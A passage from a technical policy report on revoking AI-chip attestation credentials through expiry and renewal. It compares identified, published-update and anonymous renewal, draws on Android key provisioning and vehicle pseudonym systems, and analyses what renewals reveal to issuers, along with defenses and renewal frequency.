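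With several issuers, one issuer's refusal may not be enough to block a chip's renewal. Suppose the exporting government has a weight of 40, the chip designer 30, the inspector 20 and the importing government 10, and verifiers require a total of 60. If only the exporting government withholds its update, the other three still add up to 60 and the chip passes. Raising the requirement to 61 would give the exporting government a veto, but an outage at its service could then stop every chip from attesting. As with the published-update method, renewal provides no fresh evidence, because the issuers calculate the updates without receiving anything from the chip.

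### Anonymous renewal with a proof

In both identified renewal and published updates, the issuer knows which chips it is keeping in good standing. An owner might object, particularly if the issuer is a foreign government. The chip could instead renew anonymously by proving that the issuer has not refused it.

Suppose every credential contains the chip's enrollment number in hidden form, and the issuer publishes a list of refused numbers. At renewal, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it holds a current credential and that the number inside is not on the list. The issuer then blindly signs a new credential with the same hidden number and the next week's date. To let chips prove that their numbers are absent, the issuer can sort the refused numbers and sign each neighbouring pair. If 4,102 and 4,377 are neighbours on the list, chip 4,250 proves that its number lies between those of some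 signed pair, without revealing the pair or its number.

This kind of proof makes revocation lists a burden for anonymous attestation, because the chip must produce one every time it attests. Here the chip makes the proof only once a week, and verifiers would never see the list. At that rate, even a quantum-resistant proof that took 90 seconds would be acceptable.

Some schemes replace the proof of absence with a lookup. In *zkRevoke*, by Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues, the issuer gives each credential a secret seed. For each epoch, the holder calculates a token, H(seed, epoch), where H is a hash function, and proves in zero knowledge that the token comes from a seed the issuer signed. The issuer publishes the tokens of revoked credentials at the start of the epoch, and the verifier checks whether the holder's token is among them. But the scheme would not hide a chip from the issuer at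 renewal, because the issuer chose every seed. It could calculate that week's tokens for all million chips and find the one that matched. Manimaran and colleagues designed their system mainly to stop verifiers from monitoring a credential indefinitely, and they assume that issuers do not leak information about holders.

Lueks and colleagues require the issuer to sign each holder's revocation value without learning it. Only the holder and an escrow agent know the value. A holder with revocation value v shows each verifier R = gᵛ, where g is a hash of the epoch and the verifier's name. The verifier looks for R in that epoch's revocation list. The holder must calculate g itself. Otherwise, a dishonest verifier could supply related values of g in different epochs and use them to link the holder's visits.

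The issuer could take the place of the verifier in this scheme, though Lueks and colleagues do not propose this. A holder who visits the same verifier twice in one epoch shows the same R both times, so the visits are linkable. This matters little for renewal, since a chip needs to visit the issuer only once a week. Repeated values would also be useful, because two requests with the same R in one week would suggest that someone had copied the chip's secret. To refuse a diverted chip, the exporter would give the chip's serial number to the escrow agent, who would look up v and have the corresponding R added to the list.

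The escrow agent would have to be independent of the issuer. If the two shared their records, they could identify the chip behind every renewal. Blind issuance would still prevent them from linking a renewal to the attestations that follow, provided that the chip shows R only when it renews. The owner would then have the same privacy as under identified renewal.

If the connection drops after the issuer records R but before the new credential arrives, the chip's second attempt looks like a request from a copy. Stubblebine and colleagues solve a similar problem by having the publisher store its reply until the subscriber acknowledges it. A subscriber who repeats exactly the same request gets the same reply and so gains nothing extra. A chip that stayed offline until its credential expired would probably have to re-enroll under its own identity.

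### Which method suits an exporter?

The three methods give the issuer different amounts of information.

| | Identified renewal | Published updates | Anonymous renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognizes the chip? | The issuer, at every renewal | The issuer, from its own records | Nobody, unless an escrow agent and the issuer share records |
| Must the chip be online? | Yes, to exchange messages with the issuer | Only to download the update, or someone can deliver it by hand | Yes, to exchange messages with the issuer |
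| Does the issuer receive fresh evidence? | Yes, about a particular chip | No | Only evidence that does not identify the chip |
| What does the issuer learn if a chip goes silent? | Which chip is missing | Nothing | At most, how many chips are missing |
| Where is the extra work? | One exchange per chip per epoch | One update per chip per epoch, calculated by the issuer | One proof per chip per epoch |

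Identified renewal looks like the best choice for enforcing export conditions. An exporter already knows which chips it has approved, so recognizing them at renewal reveals little about the size of a fleet. The issuer can also compare each request with sales and customs records and investigate any chip that stops renewing. However, the owner must trust the issuer with a weekly record of activity, including traces such as the time and network address of each request, which a later section examines.

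Anonymous renewal offers more privacy but makes renewal a weaker checkpoint. A chip could prove that it was running current firmware without identifying itself, because thousands of other chips could prove the same thing, but submitting an inspection report for a particular server would reveal which server it was. The issuer might notice that only 999,400 of a million chips had renewed, but it could not tell which 600 had not. This method makes most sense when owners do not trust the issuer and would otherwise refuse to take part.

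Published updates suit data centres that keep their chips off the internet, since someone could bring in the whole file on a memory stick. The issuer could make up for the lack of evidence by requiring occasional re-enrollment. It might publish a chip's weekly updates for three months, then stop until the chip proved its identity again and the owner supplied new evidence of its location. The issuer could still cut off a reported chip at the next weekly update. A diverted chip that nobody had reported would stop receiving updates within about three months, unless its new owner produced convincing evidence that it had never moved.

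## What have phones and vehicles shown about revocation by renewal?

Android phones already use a form of identified renewal, though with ordinary certificates instead of blind signatures. The Android system shows how an issuer can refuse a single device, and how older credentials can undermine the refusal. Connected vehicles carry stocks of short-lived certificates, and in some designs the issuer revokes a vehicle by giving it no more. These designs are useful because cars, like some AI clusters, are often out of contact with the issuer.

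### Why Google moved away from factory keys

A bank may want proof that its app's signing key is in a phone's secure hardware and that the phone runs genuine Android. To provide it, the phone signs a statement with an attestation key, and the bank's server follows a chain of certificates from that key to a Google root certificate. Originally the attestation key was a factory key. According to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), the company sent secret keys to phone makers, which installed them on the production line.

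A key unique to one phone would have identified it to every app, so phone makers put the same key in many phones. Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2024), a record of changes to the rules for Android devices, shows that the earlier rule required this sharing. Makers could comply by sharing each key among at least 100,000 units of a model. One leaked key then discredits the whole batch, which is the same weakness as giving every chip the same secret, but on a smaller scale.

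Keys leaked when some manufacturers shipped phones with unencrypted key files meant only for testing. Anyone who copied such a file could produce convincing attestations on another device. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from a company that makes attestation-checking software, describes a market in these files and cites community reports that a traded key often lasts only days or a couple of weeks before Google revokes it. Each revocation also affects honest owners whose phones share the key. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google's guide for app makers, says that how quickly Google revokes a key depends partly on the scale of the impact.

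Google's replacement is Remote Key Provisioning. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) says Google introduced it mainly to let phones recover after a compromise and to stop secret keys from passing through the supply chain.

### How a phone renews

1. In the factory, the phone's secure hardware generates a key pair. The manufacturer copies the public half and uploads it to Google, while the private half stays in the phone. This is the phone's identity key.
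2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone creates several new attestation key pairs and asks Google's server for a random challenge.
3. The secure hardware signs a request that contains the new public keys and the challenge. In current versions, a chain of certificates with the request lists measurements of the phone's firmware.
4. The server checks that the request comes from a registered phone, then returns certificates for the new keys.
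5. The phone stores the keys and certificates, and assigns them to apps that ask for attestation. It repeats the process when the certificates expire or the supply runs out.

A manufacturer can also certify its phones' public keys itself and upload nothing at first. A later edition of the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* discourages this because the manufacturer must first pass a security audit of its factory, its signing systems and its plans for handling incidents.

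The certificates that Google returns are attestation credentials as the term is used here, and Google is the issuer. In 2022 Bires said they were valid for up to two months. By August 2026 Google was replacing the keys every 14 days, and it describes short lifetimes as a way to stop supplying credentials to compromised phones. This cuts the maximum value of R, the time left on the credential in the exposure-window formula, from about two months to about two weeks.

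The server can also withhold keys from a phone it recognizes if the phone's software may be vulnerable, according to Android Developers' reference page *KeyStoreException*. The app then receives an error indicating that it should try again after the phone has been updated and restarted. An issuer of chip credentials could do the same, since a data-centre operator can also update firmware and reapply. Google's documents explain how refusal works but give no figures for how often it happens, so they are better evidence that the mechanism is practical than that it stops determined attackers.

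### A different key for each app

Remote Key Provisioning protects privacy without zero-knowledge proofs. The phone gives each app its own attestation key, so a bank and a game company that compare records find no key in common. Within one app, the phone may use the same key until the next rotation, so Google accepts that colluding organizations could link attestations made through that app in the same 14-day period.

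For AI chips, the equivalent would be a separate key for each customer, which would stop two customers from matching their records. One customer could still count the distinct keys it saw in a fortnight, unless the chips proved possession of a credential in zero knowledge.

Google suggests two ways to remove the remaining link. The maker of a wallet app could check the phone's attestation once and issue separate certificates for the user's credentials, although it would then learn about each enrollment. Alternatively, the phone could prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid certificate chain, though Google says this would need substantial research.

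### Dividing the server in two

Separate app keys hide nothing from Google, whose server checks the phone's identity and certifies its new keys. The original design addressed this by splitting the server in two. An earlier edition of the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* explains how the two parts could work together without either having all the information.

The phone picks a one-time secret, k, and uses it to calculate an authentication code over its new public keys. Only someone who knows k can calculate or check this code. The phone then signs k and encrypts it, together with its identity certificates, so that only the first part of the server can read them. That part confirms that a registered phone signed k, then passes k to the second part. It has no access to the new keys. The second part uses k to check the code and then certifies the keys. It can verify that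 a registered phone made them but can't identify which one.

Bires concluded that Google could not trace an attestation key back to the phone that requested it. This depends on how Google runs the servers. If both parts kept a record of k, anyone with access to both records could match them.

Google later simplified the request in Android 14, removing the encrypted section and replacing the layers of signing and encryption with a single signed object, according to Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning Changelog*. The new format, set out in Android Open Source Project's *Move CDDL into separate CDDL files*, carries the phone's identity key and the new attestation keys in one request, so whichever server checks the signature can presumably see both. Google may still divide the work after that point, but the request no longer enforces the division, and the later edition of the design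 document omits the passage about it.

Google now promises that its server keeps no lasting record of what it signs and builds no long-term profiles of devices. Phone owners could have checked part of the earlier protection by examining the request, but they have to trust this promise or rely on an auditor to confirm it. Owners of AI chips who distrust a foreign issuer would have reason to prefer blind issuance, which doesn't depend on the issuer's record-keeping.

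### The slow changeover

Bires expected Remote Key Provisioning to become mandatory with Android 13. It was still optional under Android 15, according to Android Developers, and only phones that launch with Android 16 must rely on it alone. Older phones can keep their factory keys even if their owners upgrade Android.

In 2026 Google also changed the root certificate for attestation. Phones with Remote Key Provisioning were scheduled to begin receiving certificates under a new root in February and to use only that root by 10 April. These phones could switch through ordinary renewal. Phones with factory keys cannot replace those keys and remain under the old root. One copy of the old root certificate expired on 24 May 2026, but Google had already reissued the certificate with the same key and a March 2042 expiry date.

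The change required work from verifiers too. Bayton, a reference site for people who manage Android devices, warned that after 10 April any verifier without the new root would reject phones using Remote Key Provisioning. Verifiers also had to keep the old root to accept phones with factory keys. An issuer of chip credentials would face the same problem whenever it changed its signing key, for instance to adopt a signature that resists quantum computers, as Google plans to do.

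Keeping both roots weakens security. As long as a verifier accepts factory keys, an attacker can buy a leaked one and bypass Remote Key Provisioning. Google therefore still publishes a revocation list and tells verifiers to check every certificate against it. A-SIT Plus suggests that services with higher security needs could require Remote Key Provisioning.

### What happens when a phone has no certificate

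Phones without a factory key cannot attest once they run out of valid certificates. An app that requests an attested key receives an error. If the phone has used up its supply, the error is temporary and may indicate that the app should retry when the phone has a connection. The error is permanent if the phone is not registered with the server, or if the server refuses to issue keys for a reason that an update won't fix. The error affects only attestation, so the owner can presumably still make calls and take photographs.

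In code from the Android Open Source Project (2020), a phone with both kinds of key logs a failed renewal and falls back to its factory key. This helps an honest owner whose connection has failed, but it also means the phone can still attest after Google refuses renewal, unless Google also revokes the factory key or the verifier requires the newer system.

AI chips could have the same weakness. NVIDIA's current GPUs already have identity keys and certificates that verifiers accept. If an exporter introduced expiring credentials but verifiers still accepted the old certificates alone, a smuggled chip could present its old certificate after the issuer refused to renew its new credential. To prevent this, verifiers would have to stop accepting the old certificates alone by a fixed date, after which they would reject chips that could not adopt the new system.

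Refusing to renew a credential also does not undo decisions already based on it. A government that issues a digital identity card checks the phone's attestation before putting the card on the phone. If Google later stops renewing that phone's attestation keys, the card stays on the phone, and the government has to withdraw it separately. Similarly, a customer who checks an AI chip only at the start of a three-month job will not notice if its credential expires in the second week.

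### Certificates for cars

Cars in a vehicle-to-vehicle system broadcast signed messages about their position and speed. Other cars need to know that a message comes from a genuine vehicle, but if a car signed every message under one certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could track it. Designers therefore give each car many pseudonym certificates, which do not name the car, and have it switch between them frequently.

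American and European designs both divide knowledge among authorities. In the American Security Credential Management System, one authority knows which vehicle is requesting certificates. It mixes requests from many vehicles before passing them to a second authority, which signs the certificates without knowing which vehicles will receive them. The second authority encrypts the certificates so that the first cannot read them when it passes them back. In the European design, an enrolment authority knows the vehicle and confirms its good standing, and a separate authorization authority issues the pseudonyms. Unlike Google's two servers, these authorities could belong to different organizations, which would make it harder for them to share records secretly.

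*Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge* (Correia, Correia and Rodrigues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of revoking a car's credentials. Three designs that follow a European industry group's standard, V-token, IFAL and PRESERVE, use implicit revocation. They revoke only the car's long-term certificate, which it needs to obtain more pseudonyms, and let its existing pseudonyms expire. American pilots supported by Volkswagen, Mazda and Nissan instead publish a revocation list covering the car's pseudonyms for the current and future time slots.

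The list revokes a car sooner, but an observer who kept records can use it to link the car's earlier messages from the current slot. Verifier-local revocation allows similar linking. Waiting for the slot to end protects the car's privacy but lengthens the exposure window. An exporter with an emergency revocation list for AI chips would face the same choice if the list could identify a chip's attestations from the current week.

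Shorter slots reduce both problems but require more pseudonyms. Correia and colleagues calculate that a car needs 72 pseudonyms a day to be unlinkable from one 20-minute slot to the next, and 288 a day with five-minute slots. At 288 per car, revoking 1,000 cars for a day would cover 288,000 pseudonyms. The issuer can send the revocation list in a compact form, but verifiers still have to store or search the expanded version.

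Their own design lets the issuer revoke one pseudonym for any part of its lifetime. Revocation data grows with the logarithm of the number of slots, so five-minute slots need 16 entries per pseudonym instead of 288. In their tests, a client could authenticate in 0.5 to 3.5 milliseconds, and revocation remained efficient with one-second slots. Short slots therefore have much less of a drawback, though verifiers must again receive revocation data.

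### Activation codes

A car may go weeks without a reliable connection, so its designers would like to load it with many certificates. But a large stock makes implicit revocation slow. If a car holds three years of certificates and the issuer can only refuse to supply more, a stolen car may remain trusted for three years.

Activation codes solve this problem. The issuer encrypts each week's certificates under a different code before loading them into the car, then releases the codes week by week. A revoked car keeps its stored certificates but gets no new codes, so it cannot decrypt the next week's certificates. The IFAL scheme is named after this principle, "Issue First, Activate Later".

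Sending every car its own code each week would take as many messages as there are cars. A binary tree lets one short broadcast serve all of them. Suppose there are eight cars:

```
                  1-8
            /             \
         1-4               5-8
        /    \            /    \
     1-2      3-4      5-6      7-8
     / \      / \      / \      / \
    1   2    3   4    5   6    7   8
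```

For each week, the issuer picks a secret random value for the top of the tree. It calculates the two values below any value v as H(v, 0) and H(v, 1), where H is a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The value at the bottom of each branch is one car's activation code for that week. Anyone who knows a value can calculate every value below it but none above or beside it.

If all eight cars are in good standing, the issuer broadcasts the top value, and each car calculates its own code from it. Now suppose the issuer wants to revoke car 3. It broadcasts three values:

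- the value for 1-2, from which cars 1 and 2 calculate their codes
- the value for 4, which is car 4's code
- the value for 5-8, from which the other four cars calculate theirs

Car 3 receives the same broadcast but cannot calculate its code, because none of the three values lies above it in the tree. The other cars cannot calculate that code either, so they cannot supply it. If the issuer also revokes car 7, it broadcasts the values for 1-2, 4, 5-6 and 8. The next week's tree starts from a new random value, so old codes are useless.

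The broadcast stays small even for a much larger fleet. A tree with 20 levels below the top has room for 1,048,576 chips. Revoking one chip takes 20 values, or 320 bytes at 16 bytes each. Revoking 1,000 chips scattered through the tree takes at most about 10,000 values, or 160 kilobytes, plus labels showing where each value belongs. The published updates described earlier would take 112 megabytes a week for a million chips. If the eight chips in a server shared a branch, revoking the whole server would take only 17 values, but the gap in the broadcast would reveal that the issuer had refused a group of eight.

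Like published updates, activation codes require nothing from the device, so a car or chip that nobody has reported can keep using its certificates until they run out. The issuer also has to guard the secret values for future weeks, because anyone who stole them could unlock the certificates of every revoked device.

### Smuggled chips, large fleets and isolated clusters

Android provides little evidence about diversion. Selling a phone abroad is normally legitimate, so Google has no reason to refuse renewal when a phone changes hands. The renewal request is designed to show that the hardware is genuine and the software acceptable, not who owns the phone or where it is. A smuggled AI chip with genuine hardware and up-to-date firmware would pass the same tests. Android's experience is therefore most relevant to leaked keys and vulnerable firmware, and an exporter would have to add its own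 checks for diversion.

Most phone owners want their phones to pass attestation and will install an update if that fixes a failure, but a chip smuggler may prefer to extract the chip's identity key and renew with a software copy. The trade in leaked Android keys shows that people will pay to defeat attestation even on consumer devices. AI servers are worth far more than phones, so their identity keys would need stronger protection. Google's highest-security option keeps keys in a separate tamper-resistant chip, which an accredited laboratory must have tested against highly capable attackers.

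**Concentrated ownership** weakens the privacy methods that phones and cars use. An attestation that could have come from any of 100,000 phones hides its owner well, because those phones belong to many thousands of people. A single company might own 100,000 AI chips, so an attestation that could have come from any of them would hide the chip but not the company. Customers usually know which company they are renting from anyway. Dividing knowledge between two authorities would also be less effective, because the timing of a large batch of requests could reveal who owned the chips.

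Renewal is easier to administer when there are few owners. A phone company cannot discuss each failed renewal with the customer, but a chip issuer could call a data centre's operator and ask for missing records. A mistake would have greater consequences, however, because one wrong decision could affect thousands of chips that customers were using.

Some AI clusters have no internet connection, so Remote Key Provisioning is a poor model for them. Activation codes suit them better because, like published updates, they can arrive on a memory stick with no data leaving the site. An operator could load the locked credentials during an inspection, and the next inspection would have to take place before they ran out.

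## What does the issuer still learn at each renewal?

A chip that renews online has to contact the issuer, whereas a data centre that receives activation codes on a memory stick sends nothing back. If the cryptography works perfectly, so that the issuer can't recognize its own signatures, and verifiers never have to query the issuer, it learns nothing from their checks, not even that they take place. Manimaran and colleagues call this property unobservable verification. The issuer still sees the renewals, and under identified renewal it knows which chip made each one.

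### What one request contains

AMD already runs a service that certifies the attestation keys of its data-centre processors on request. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the request contains a hardware ID unique to the processor and the security patch levels of its firmware. AMD's server, like any web server, can presumably also record the time of the request and the network address it came from.

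These requests show little about what the processor is doing, because the certificate lasts seven years and customers can fetch certificates early, even for firmware that AMD has not yet released. A request doesn't prove that the processor is switched on or show which firmware it runs.

A chip that renewed every week would make 364 requests in seven years. With each request, the chip would sign a new nonce with its identity key, which would show that it was powered and connected at that moment, unless somebody had extracted the key. If the issuer renewed only patched chips, the request would also have to include signed firmware measurements.

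The issuer can learn more from requests that arrive together. Eight requests from one address within a second probably come from one server that has just restarted. Four thousand requests within ten minutes, after a period with none, suggest that a whole building has regained power.

A renewal doesn't show how hard a chip is working or for whom, because an idle chip renews the same way a busy one does. To learn that, the issuer would need something like Fleet Intelligence, an optional NVIDIA monitoring service that renewal doesn't require. Its software reports utilization, power use, temperature and errors, and lets an operator view its GPUs by site and chart their downtime.

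### How requests become a history

Suppose an issuer keeps every renewal request from one operator for a year. In January, 4,000 chips renew each week from a single site, and by June 7,000 do. The issuer already knew from the export authorization that the operator had bought 3,000 more chips, but now it also knows when they went into service. In August, 1,000 chips miss two renewals and then renew from an address in another city, so the operator has probably moved them. In October, every chip at the first site misses a renewal, which suggests a serious outage.

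With weekly renewal, the issuer misses many shorter events. If a site loses power on Tuesday and recovers on Friday, its chips can still renew on Sunday as usual. With hourly renewal, the issuer would see almost every outage longer than an hour, and it would hold 8,760 records per chip each year instead of 52. Shorter validity periods reduce the exposure window but give the issuer a more detailed history.

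Someone watching the network could compile a cruder history without the issuer's help. Encryption hides a request's contents, but the RFC Editor's *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, a guide to keeping users' identities separate from their online activity, warns that the timing and size of encrypted traffic can also reveal information. If every renewal used two kilobytes, an observer who saw 20 megabytes go to the issuer on a Sunday could estimate that the site had 10,000 chips.

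### Matching renewals to attestations by time

A blind signature prevents the issuer from recognizing a credential, but timing can still link a renewal to an attestation. Suppose a customer requests an attestation from a chip whose credential has expired, and the chip renews it and answers a minute later. If the customer tells the issuer when this happened, the issuer can look up which chips renewed during that minute.

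The number of chips that could have produced the attestation is called the anonymity set. In the Privacy Pass architecture, the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, warns of this problem when a client fetches a token in response to a website's challenge. The anonymity set then contains only the clients that began fetching a token between the challenge and the reply. If chips renew evenly over time, its average size is

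k = N × w / T

where N is the number of chips, T is the time between one chip's renewals and w is the length of the window. One million chips renewing over a week of 10,080 minutes give a set of about 99 for a one-minute window. A ten-second window leaves 16 or 17 chips, and a one-second window fewer than two.

A second match would usually identify the chip. Suppose the customer rents one chip for two weeks and therefore knows that two attestations a week apart came from the same hardware. If chips choose a new random time to renew each week, each of the other 98 candidates has a 1 in 10,080 chance of also renewing in the second window, so the chance that any of them does is about 1%.

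Heavy traffic makes matching by time harder. The blog Cryptography Engineering discusses Cloudflare, an internet company that both issues and accepts Privacy Pass tokens. Cloudflare handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, which probably makes such matching difficult, though the blog's own quick analysis gave mixed results. A million chips renewing weekly would make fewer than two requests a second, which would do very little to prevent matching.

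A shared epoch boundary solves most of the problem. Every chip collects next week's credential before midnight on Sunday and starts using it at midnight. An attestation at one minute past midnight could then come from any of the million chips, because they all switch at the same time regardless of when they renewed.

Chips that renew late can still be identified by when they renewed. If a server has been off over the weekend, its chips may fail to attest on Tuesday morning, renew, and attest successfully two minutes later. A verifier who sees the failure and then the success can ask the issuer which chips renewed in between. If 600 chips a day renew late, one renews every 2.4 minutes on average, so there may be only one candidate. The chip could wait a random time before attesting again, but this would delay the customer.

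### How attributes shrink the anonymity set

A credential can certify facts besides its epoch, and each fact a chip discloses rules out the chips for which it is false. The table starts with one million chips whose renewals are spread evenly over the week. The shares are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes they are independent.

| What the verifier learns | Share of the remaining chips | Chips left |
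|---|---|---|
| The credential is valid | All | 1,000,000 |
| The chip's model | 1 in 5 | 200,000 |
| Its region | 1 in 10 | 20,000 |
| Its owner's class, such as "university" | 1 in 20 | 1,000 |
| The day on which the credential expires | 1 in 7 | 143 |
| The hour | 1 in 24 | 6 |
| The minute | 1 in 60 | Usually just the chip itself |

The expiry time does the most to identify a chip. If each credential lasts exactly seven days from renewal, its expiry time reveals when the chip renewed, so the issuer can match an attestation to a renewal even if the chip waits days before attesting. Knowing the expiry time to the minute is enough to narrow a million chips to about 99.

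Real attributes are rarely independent. All 1,000 university chips of one model in one region might belong to the same university, and an attestation would then reveal the owner. AMD offers cloud companies an arrangement that can likewise reveal the owner while hiding which of its processors signed the attestation. The processor can sign with a key derived from a secret seed dedicated to the cloud company instead of one unique to the chip, according to documentation from the software company enclaive. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) also defines an identifier for each cloud company.

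Even the issuer's name can reveal something about the holder. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes a standard for issuing digital credentials, gives the example of a vaccination record issued by a military organization. Anyone who checks it can infer that the holder is in the military. Similarly, a separate issuer for defence ministries' chips would reveal which chips belong to those ministries. The foundation suggests that several organizations share one issuer, with safeguards against one of them issuing credentials in another's name.

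A dishonest issuer could use attributes to track chips. The IETF points out that a single yes-or-no field is enough to follow one client if the issuer sets it to "yes" for that client alone. Twenty such fields have 1,048,576 combinations, enough to give each of a million chips a different one. A standard for chip credentials should therefore fix the permitted attributes and their values. Chips should also disclose only what each check requires. For example, a chip could prove in zero knowledge that its firmware is recent enough without revealing the exact version.

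### Defenses and their costs

Giving many chips the same expiry time is the easiest defense, but a chip that enrolls shortly before that time gets a credential for only a few days, and renewals tend to bunch before the deadline. The OpenID Foundation also suggests randomizing each expiry date within a period such as 24 hours. Rounding to a shared time is safer for a chip that shows one credential many times, since a random date could identify it.

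Renewing early at a random moment spreads out the requests and makes it harder for a network observer to tell which chips share a server. If each chip renews at a random moment in the 24 hours before the boundary, it renews 12 hours early on average, which lengthens the average exposure window by the same amount.

Collecting single-use tokens in advance also separates renewal from use, but the IETF warns that clients can pass such tokens to one another, so approved chips could collect them for a smuggled one. Stocks of tokens are also hard to manage, as the Hasso Plattner Institute has observed of the European Union's digital identity wallet, which uses batches of one-time credentials. A reusable credential that depends on a secret inside the chip avoids both problems, provided that the secret stays there.

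**Relays** hide the data centre's network address from the issuer. The relay receives the address but can't read the encrypted request, while the issuer can read the request but doesn't receive the original address. Under identified renewal, the issuer still learns which chip is renewing, but not where it connects from. This protects an owner who doesn't want the issuer to map its sites, but it also removes a clue that might have exposed a diversion. A relay hides more when more owners use it, and one that served a single company would hide almost nothing. The RFC Editor guide says this favours a few large relays.

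Dummy requests could hide the number of chips from anyone watching the network, but not from the issuer, which would have to recognize the dummies and discard them. The guide says that padding and fake traffic are usually too expensive, but renewals are small and infrequent. With renewals of two kilobytes each, an operator with 10,000 chips could double its requests by sending an extra 20 megabytes a week.

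**Batch renewal by the operator** hides when individual chips were switched on. The operator's server gathers signed requests over a day or two, submits them together, and distributes the credentials. The issuer sees one address and one time for the whole fleet, but it also receives a complete list of the operator's active chips at once. A fault in the server could leave all of those chips without credentials. The evidence is also slightly older, since a chip could sign its request on Friday and leave the building on Saturday, before the operator submits the batch.

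Separate bodies could check identities and sign credentials, as in the vehicle systems. If an inspectorate checked identities, the signing body and a verifier could still match times, but they would need the inspectorate's records to identify the chip. Correia and colleagues suggest a similar separation for cases where the authority that issues pseudonyms might collude with verifiers. This would require a second organization to fund and trust, and another service that has to work every week. The inspectorate would still have the history of renewals.

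Separating the roles matters most if the exporting government checks attestations itself, perhaps during inspections. It would then identify the chips, sign their credentials and verify their attestations. The IETF considers it inappropriate to identify clients individually when one organization performs all three roles, because that organization may be able to link their activities. A government that wanted to inspect anonymous attestations would do better to leave renewal to another organization.

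### What collusion or a legal order can undo

Relays and separate bodies protect the owner only while the organizations keep their records apart. The RFC Editor guide says that no protocol can currently guarantee this. It recommends contracts that forbid logging and sharing, audits to check compliance, and splitting the information further so that more parties would have to cooperate to combine their records.

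A court or security agency with authority over both the relay and the issuer could order them to combine their records. Deleting records would protect past renewals, but an order could also require both organizations to keep records from then on. Placing the relay in the importing country and the issuer in the exporting country would help because neither government could easily compel both, though the governments might still cooperate if they are close allies.

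Even if ordered to, the issuer could not unblind a properly blinded signature or identify a chip from an expiry date that a million chips share. The only method left would be matching by time, which is a strong reason to require every chip to renew before the boundary.

Schemes that use ordinary signatures, as Android does, depend much more on the issuer's honesty. The issuer sees each signature and can recognize it later if it keeps a copy. The OpenID Foundation therefore tells issuers to discard signatures and keys that could help a verifier track someone. But deletion may not be enough. *Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest issuer of one-time credentials could mark them in a way that users cannot detect. Any verifier with a short tracing key could then identify the holders, even if the issuer kept no record of what it signed. The paper proposes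 lightweight countermeasures.

### Who should have the history?

Regulators have good reason to want a history that names each chip. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Most diversions are not obvious, but regulators would have reason to ask about a server that stops renewing for six weeks and then renews from an unfamiliar network. Old records are also useful in investigations. If an informant identifies a crooked broker in 2029, investigators will want to know where that broker's servers were in 2027.

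Owners would be giving a foreign body a record of when they expand, which sites they use and how often those sites fail. A competitor would value that information, and so might an investor before a company announced its results. NVIDIA seems to expect such concerns even about its own monitoring service, which it describes in its announcement as opt-in and customer-installed. NVIDIA has also released the source code of the service's monitoring software so that customers can check what the software collects. An issuer could do the same with its renewal software.

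Host governments also worry that combined records from every operator in a country would show how much AI computing power it had and where, including any that its armed forces used. The records would also show an attacker whether an attempt to disable a site had succeeded. Even a government that trusted the exporter might doubt that the exporter could keep them from being stolen.

The proposed US law does not settle how much of a chip's history regulators need. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that would require a mechanism for reliably verifying whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that facility inspections, company attestations or location signals could all meet this requirement. Regulators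 could use any of these to check for diversion without a permanent log of the chip's activity.

The decision to renew or refuse needs surprisingly little:

| Data | Does the issuer need it to decide? |
|---|---|
| The chip's enrollment number and proof that it holds its identity key | Yes |
| Whether the issuer has marked the chip for refusal | Yes |
| The last week in which the chip renewed | Yes, if a long silence triggers re-enrollment |
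| Firmware version | Only whether it is acceptable |
| Evidence of location | Only the result and date of the check |
| Network address | Only if the issuer uses it as evidence of location |
| Exact time of the request | No |
| The blinded request and its signature | No, once the chip has its credential |
| Utilization, workloads and customers | No |

The issuer can detect that a chip hasn't renewed for six weeks without keeping a log. It stores the week number of each chip's last renewal and overwrites it at the next one. If the stored number is 10 and the current week is 16, the issuer asks the chip to re-enroll.

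Overwriting would, however, destroy the old records that investigators want. As a reasonable compromise, the issuer could delete exact times and network addresses within days, but record the weeks in which each chip renewed and whether it passed its checks. It could keep this record for as long as diversions usually take to discover. If discovery takes six months, deleting everything after 90 days would lose the weeks around the diversion. The issuer could keep full records for chips under investigation.

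The coarser record would still show growth and long outages, so owners might want an independent custodian to hold it and release a chip's history only when a regulator gives specific grounds. Legislation could add further protection. The European Union's law on digital identity wallets, which the Hasso Plattner Institute quotes, requires a technical framework that prevents issuers of certified personal details from obtaining data that would let them track how people use those details. A similar rule for AI chips could let the issuer see renewals but forbid it from collecting verifiers' records of attestations, which would make matching renewals to attestations by time illegal as well as difficult.

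## How often should chips renew?

Shorter validity periods give the issuer a more detailed record of each chip's activity, but they also shorten the exposure window. The reduction can be calculated with a simple model.

### Exposure and load

The exposure window is the sum of D, the delay in detecting the problem, R, the time left on the chip's credentials when the issuer finds out, and G, any grace period. Suppose that each credential lasts for a period T, and that a chip always holds k more credentials for the periods after the current one. If the news is equally likely to reach the issuer at any moment, the current credential has T/2 left on average and T at most. Each credential in reserve adds another T. For a given D, then:

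- average exposure = D + G + (k + ½)T
- longest exposure = D + G + (k + 1)T

The same formulas apply to early renewal. A chip that collects its weekly credential a day early holds a spare one-seventh of the time, so k is 1/7.

The issuer's load is N/T, where N is the number of chips and T is the time between renewals. If requests are spread evenly, ten million chips would make about 17 a second with weekly renewal, 116 with daily and 2,800 with hourly. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites, first issued more than ten million in a day in September 2025, according to ISRG, the nonprofit that runs it. Renewing ten million chips' credentials daily would therefore need about as much capacity as one web issuer already has.

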